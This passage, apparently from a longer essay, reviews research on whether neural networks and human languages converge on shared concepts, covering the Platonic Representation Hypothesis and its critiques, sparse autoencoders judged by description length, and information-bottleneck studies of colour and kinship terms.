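Evidence also comes from much larger networks trained on richer data, in this case photographs and text. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and the analogy treats photographs and sentences as different shadows of the same world.

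A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and inputs with similar lists are neighbours. Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model, and the ten whose captions were nearest to its own according to the language model. The score is the average share of pictures that appear in both sets of ten. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, and identical ones 1.

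Huh and colleagues compared models by the fraction of nearest neighbours their representations share. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. Better language models tended to share more neighbours with better vision models, but the highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

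They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and a bias towards simplicity rules out needlessly complicated alternatives. They also prove a result for an idealised world. Some networks learn by telling pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs chosen at random. The best such network makes the similarity of a and b equal, up to a constant, to

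log( P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

If every event had exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities and the similarities would be the same for pictures and captions. Real captions leave things out, so the proof doesn't cover them. In one test, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and separately by how words for them occur in text. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours. But people wrote the text, and cameras record colours in three channels designed to suit human eyes.

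### What later tests found

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores can rise even when networks aren't converging. Some measures compare every variable in one network with every variable in the other. Wider networks have more variables, so more of them match by chance. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 possible pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to have a good match by chance.

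Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling which captions went with which pictures and recording the scores with no real relationship left. After the correction, the trend towards overall similarity largely vanished, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained. They propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which items are neighbours.

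Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the overall trend toward convergence can disappear because of how the correction handles the best match between layers, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that kept their trend and those that lost it differ in what they compare, as well as in scale.

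*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found a more basic problem. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a vision model and a language model may pick the same neighbour for a car because there are hardly any other cars. With millions of pictures, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Enlarging the collection to 15 million reduced their agreement score for ten neighbours from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop reflects a real difference between pictures and text.

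Agreement stayed stable as the collection grew if the neighbourhood always covered the nearest 1%. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. The division between broad and fine isn't perfectly clean, however. When all pictures were ranked by similarity, agreement between vision and language models reached 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models, but within single categories it reached 77–85%. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words.

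Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models mostly don't continue the upward trend when they measured ability with reasoning tests, though the trend partly continues when they measured it with tests of predicting text.

The shared categories support the view that predictors learn human-like concepts, at least for concepts like "dog" and "car". But people took the photographs, chose the subjects and wrote the captions, so two models could agree about dogs because people photograph and write about dogs as a group, whether or not every good predictor of the world would have to group them that way. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could also make those systems resemble one another. Broad agreement isn't enough for the diamond's owner anyway, because almost any model would represent a diamond and a good fake similarly.

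### Why similar geometry is weaker than shared concepts

Suppose one network describes fruit with two variables, size and sweetness. A second network uses their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. This is a rotation of the first description (with one axis flipped), so the distances between fruits, and therefore each fruit's nearest neighbours, are the same in both networks. But neither variable in the second network measures size or sweetness alone.

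The concepts remain easy to recover, since adding the second network's two variables and dividing by √2 gives the size. In a network with 1,000 variables, specifying a complete rotation takes 499,500 numbers, but reading off one concept takes only 1,000. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the Jacobians of language and vision models, which describe how a function's output responds to small changes in its input, agree approximately up to a rotation. This agreement supports the idea that concepts are recoverable, but it is not evidence for or against explicit ones. It is also much stronger than a score of 0.16 for shared neighbours.

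Geometry doesn't determine what a variable refers to either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the debate to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a variable is high for diamonds and also for convincing fakes, it might represent "diamond" and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "diamond or convincing fake" and always be right. This would be just as unclear if two networks had identical geometry. The theorems on shared variables help more, because they give conditions under which one model's variable determines another's, but researchers have to check those conditions before applying the theorems.

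### Choosing a network's features by description length

To extract separate concepts from a network, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes each of the first network's internal states as a combination of a few entries, or features, from a large dictionary. They hope that each feature stands for something a person could name. But if the only goals are accuracy and few features per state, the best dictionary explains nothing, because it just has one entry for every state.

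*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies minimum description length to this problem. It uses a two-part code in which the dictionary is the model part and the features used for each state are the data part. The table illustrates this with invented sizes for three dictionaries that reproduce a million states equally well. Each dictionary entry takes 8,000 bits, and the strength of each active feature takes 8 bits.

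| Features in the dictionary | Active in each state | Dictionary | Description of the states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40 | 8 million bits | 720 million bits | 728 million bits |
| 16,384 | 20 | 131 million bits | 440 million bits | 571 million bits |
| 1 million, one for each state | 1 | 8,000 million bits | 28 million bits | 8,028 million bits |

The middle dictionary has the shortest total because its features are specific enough to keep the descriptions short but general enough to reuse. This favours Ruthenis's argument that storing shared information once produces useful parts. However, the best dictionary grows with the number of states, as Brown's longer pattern did with more frames, so the method doesn't identify one correct set of concepts. The states it describes also come from a network that may have learned its categories from human text. And the researchers require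 each state to be a combination of a few features, so shortness isn't the only condition.

### The same picture from tidy and untidy networks

Better performance doesn't guarantee a better-organized network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One learned to reproduce the picture by gradient descent. The other came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favorites from sets of slightly altered copies, and nobody had to aim for a skull from the start.

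The two networks looked very different inside. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" and "entangled", meaning that it splits what should be one piece of information into disconnected parts and mixes unrelated pieces together. The evolved network came close to storing each regularity once, separately from the others. Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models trained by gradient descent may also have fractured and entangled representations, which could make it harder for them to generalise and to keep learning.

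This fits Demski's doubt that fitting the data well is enough to divide a program into meaningful parts. It is weaker evidence that compression would also fail to do so, because gradient descent wasn't optimizing for a short description, and storing a regularity once instead of repeatedly should make the description shorter. Copying a single picture is also an unusual task, which encourages reuse much less than predicting a varied world does.

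The evolved network may be tidy partly because people chose which pictures to breed. Picbreeder's visitors saw only the pictures, but they could easily have preferred ones whose offspring changed in sensible ways, such as a face that grew wider while staying symmetrical. Networks with separate parts for width and symmetry would then have survived more often. Repeating the experiment with an automatic rule in place of the visitors would help separate the effect of human taste from that of open-ended search.

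If fractured representations are common in large networks, the diamond owner's predictor might have several partial "diamond" variables, each reliable in some kinds of scene. She could find one that worked in every test she tried and still not know that the predictor used a different one when a thief was in the room.

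## Whether human categories are themselves short codes

People are also learners with far more experience than they can store. If their concepts are close to the best possible summary of that experience, there is reason to expect another efficient learner to find the same ones, but it may not if the concepts mainly serve other purposes.

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that categories reflect features that tend to occur together. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) explains why, on Rosch's account, "chair" is easier to learn and use than either "furniture" or "kitchen chair". Pieces of furniture have few concrete features in common, while "kitchen chair" conveys little more than "chair". Later researchers expressed this balance between general and specific categories as a formula and tested it on vocabularies, which record how people divide things into categories.

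### The trade-off between complexity and accuracy

The formula comes from the *information bottleneck*, a method for compressing one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. Suppose a speaker sees a colour and names it, and a listener uses the word to guess the colour. The best set of words minimises

I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

Here U is the actual colour, M is the speaker's impression of it, which may be uncertain, and W is the word. The first term, called complexity, is the number of bits the word carries about the impression. I(W;U), called accuracy, is the number of bits it carries about the actual colour. One bit of accuracy offsets β bits of complexity.

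Suppose red, yellow, green and blue are equally common. The speaker never mistakes red or yellow, but a fifth of the colours that seem green are really blue, and a fifth of those that seem blue are really green. The table compares three vocabularies, and lower totals are better.

| Words | Complexity | Accuracy | Total if β = 2 | Total if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each colour | 2 | 1.64 | −1.28 | −6.20 |
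| Green and blue share a word | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.50 | −6.00 |
| Red and yellow share a word | 1.5 | 1.14 | −0.78 | −4.20 |

Merging green and blue reduces complexity by half a bit and accuracy by only 0.14 bits, because the speaker often confuses the two. Merging red and yellow reduces complexity by the same amount but reduces accuracy by half a bit. Of these three vocabularies, the one that merges green and blue is best for β between 1 and about 3.6, and the one with four separate words is best above that.

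Complexity in this sense is the number of bits a word carries each time someone uses it, not the length of a program. It doesn't include the length of the word's definition.

### Kinship terms and colour words

Kemp and Regier (2012), in *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, used a measure of complexity closer to Kolmogorov's. They counted the logical rules needed to define all of a language's kinship terms from basic ideas such as "parent", "older" and "female", as Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025) explain in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*. Kemp and Regier also measured how uncertain a listener would remain about which relative the speaker meant, giving more weight to relatives people mention often. For example, the English word "brother" doesn't specify whether the brother is older or younger, which leaves one bit of uncertainty if both are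 equally likely. Vietnamese has separate words for older and younger brothers.

Kemp and Regier concluded that real kinship systems are close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and informativeness. According to Levinson (2012), in *Kinship and Human Thought*, their sample contained 487 systems, and there are about 10⁵⁵ possible ways to group the 56 relatives they considered. The real systems all fell within a tiny fraction of these possibilities.

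This is good evidence that kinship categories have short definitions, but only in a language that already contains "parent" and "female". It doesn't show that defining those two concepts would shorten a program that starts from raw observations.

Levinson raises two further doubts. Many of the 487 systems may descend from a few ancestral systems, in which case they are not independent evidence. Social life also shapes the systems. The "Crow" system tends to occur in societies whose clans follow the mother's line, and the "Omaha" system in those whose clans follow the father's. The two are mirror images, so their definitions are probably about equally long, and simplicity alone couldn't explain why a society uses one rather than the other.

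The evidence on colour doesn't depend on a choice of logical rules. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) used the names that speakers of American English and 110 languages of non-industrialised societies gave to 330 coloured chips. It modelled the impression of each chip as a small cloud of nearby colours, in a space based on human vision, and found the β at which each language came closest to the optimum.

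On average, the languages fell short of the optimum by 0.18 in units of accuracy, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by counting common colour words. The optimal vocabularies also resembled the real ones. On a scale where 0 means identical, they differed by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.47 for the earlier theory. Only β varied between languages.

Zaslavsky and colleagues tested each language using estimates, drawn from other languages, of how often people need to talk about each colour. This guards against fitting the theory to the language being tested, but the estimates still came from how people name colours, so they aren't an independent measure of need. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended the approach to names for animals and manufactured objects.

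### Many systems can be close to optimal

Each value of β has its own optimum, and together these optima form a curve. A language with few colour words and a language with many can both lie close to it, so being near the curve doesn't single out one set of concepts.

For kinship, the information bottleneck may rule out nothing at all. Le and colleagues point out that people rarely mistake one relative for another, so the speaker's impression M is the same as the actual relative U. They then prove that

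information lost ≥ H(U) − complexity

with equality whenever the listener interprets the words ideally. Every possible vocabulary is then exactly on the curve. Suppose a family has eight equally common relatives and four words that each cover two of them. Each word carries 2 of the 3 bits needed to identify a relative, whether it covers two brothers or a grandmother and a nephew. Kemp and Regier's measure would separate these vocabularies, because odd pairs take longer to define.

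Like any explicit concept, a grouping of relatives shortens a program only if it saves bits elsewhere, for example by helping to predict a relative's age. The colour results also depend on the fact that speakers see imperfectly and can't use a separate word for everything. This supports the view that concepts come from shortness combined with some other limit.

### Whether other learners reach the same trade-off

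*Simple kinship systems are more learnable* describes experiments in which people learned simpler invented kinship systems more easily, and their mistakes tended to make the systems simpler but less informative. The pressure to be informative must therefore come from something other than learning, perhaps from conversation. A lone predictor doesn't converse, but it still needs to keep useful information in order to predict.

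Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks to play a game of telling colours apart. The networks' vocabularies reached trade-offs between accuracy and complexity very similar to those of human languages, which suggests that efficient colour words don't require human biology. But the result depended on the networks communicating in discrete symbols, and a predictor's internal variables don't have to be discrete.

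Language models seem to share some of this tendency. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) gave models a few colours, each written as three numbers and paired at random with an invented label. A model then labelled all 330 colours, and a sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. All four models tested this way moved towards the optimal curve, mostly within about four rounds. Only Gemini 2.0 produced naming systems as varied in complexity as human ones, while the others settled on simple ones.

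Imel and Zaslavsky did not tell the models that the numbers were colours, but the models may have recognised them, since colours are often written this way on the web. When the researchers instead described circles by two numbers, one for size and one for the angle of a line inside the circle, Gemini did poorly until they gave it pictures. What the models had already learned about colour may therefore explain part of the result.

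### Comparing human and language-model categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that human categories are not especially efficient. The researchers collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic psychology studies, including ratings of how typical each item is of its category, such as how typical a robin is of birds. They compared these with the internal representations of more than 40 language models. Like the networks that seem to be converging, these models learned from human data.

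The researchers sorted each model's representations into as many clusters as there were human categories. At each model's best layer, the clusters' agreement with the human categories was about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. BERT-large, a small model by current standards, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. But the models matched people's judgments of how typical an item is of its category much less closely. For most models, the similarity between an item and its category's name correlated below 0.2 with people's ratings, and BERT's 0.38 was among the highest.

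Shani and colleagues measured the inefficiency of categories by adding the bits that a category reveals about an item to the average squared distance between items and the centre of their category. The models' clusters always had lower totals than the human categories. The researchers concluded that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance and support flexible reasoning.

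That conclusion goes further than the measurement allows. The distances are measured in the model's representation, and the clusters were made with k-means, which works by reducing those distances. Suppose a model places four items at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. K-means would pair 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, for a total of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If people paired 0 with 10 and 1 with 11 because of a feature missing from the model's representation, their total would be 1 + 25 = 26, even if their grouping were ideal for their purposes. The result shows that people don't group things by the model's distances, but not that their categories are inefficient summaries of human experience. Many of the categories are also broad, like "furniture", and such categories are already poor summaries on Rosch's account.

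Tests that use models' answers avoid this problem. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people and eight language models rated emotional situations on 17 dimensions, such as how a person might judge their causes or consequences. The models reproduced the broad arrangement of 15 emotions, but the emotion could be identified far more reliably from their ratings than from people's. The models' categories were more uniform and had sharper boundaries.

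*The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name a member of various categories. For a tree, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31% of people's first answers. In the 14 categories with full human data, the models effectively used 2.2 different answers and people used 8.9. The models' answers clearly concentrate on a few examples, so the weak correlations in the earlier study may partly reflect how it measured typicality. But the models' most common answer matched people's in only 5 of the 14 categories. Some of the uniformity may also come from how companies train models to answer, and that training needn't affect the categories the models use to predict.

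*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* reaches a more favourable conclusion from 4.7 million judgements in which models compared objects three at a time. So the answer seems to depend on whether researchers examine a model's internal distances, the comparisons it makes or the examples it favours.

Researchers also disagree about whether efficient compression makes a model more capable. Shani and colleagues found no correlation between their efficiency measure and scores on a general knowledge test. Conklin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, found that how close a model's compression is to optimal predicts its performance on many tests. The two groups measured compression differently, so both results could be right.

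### Needs, senses and memory

The best categories for one learner can be poor ones for another that needs to know different things. Suppose a speaker has to use the same word for two things. If each comes up 5% of the time, this loses an average of 0.1 bits per message. If each comes up 45% of the time, it loses 0.9 bits. Languages differ in their words for snow and ice partly because people in some places need to talk about them more, according to research listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography.

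Better senses can also change which categories are optimal. In the example with four colours, a person with β = 2 should use one word for green and blue. A learner with the same β and a camera that never confused the two would lose half a bit of accuracy by merging them, so it should keep them separate.

A learner with more memory can store more categories, which corresponds to a higher β. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models that process both pictures and text use 21 common colour terms, while studies of people find 11 basic ones. The extra terms might reflect a larger capacity, or just the captions the models learned from. People also have to retrieve concepts quickly, which favours small vocabularies but may not apply equally to machines.

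Human concepts are probably easier to recover from a learner that has more memory than from one that has different senses or needs. If a learner only splits "blue" into light and dark blue, anyone can recover "blue" by combining them. A predictor with a thousand categories of gemstone might have no single variable for "diamond", but its owner could list the categories that count as diamond. If the predictor grouped stones by how they look on camera, a diamond and a good fake would belong to the same category, and no list of categories could separate them. People distinguish the two because they buy, sell and test diamonds, but the predictor may have no such need.
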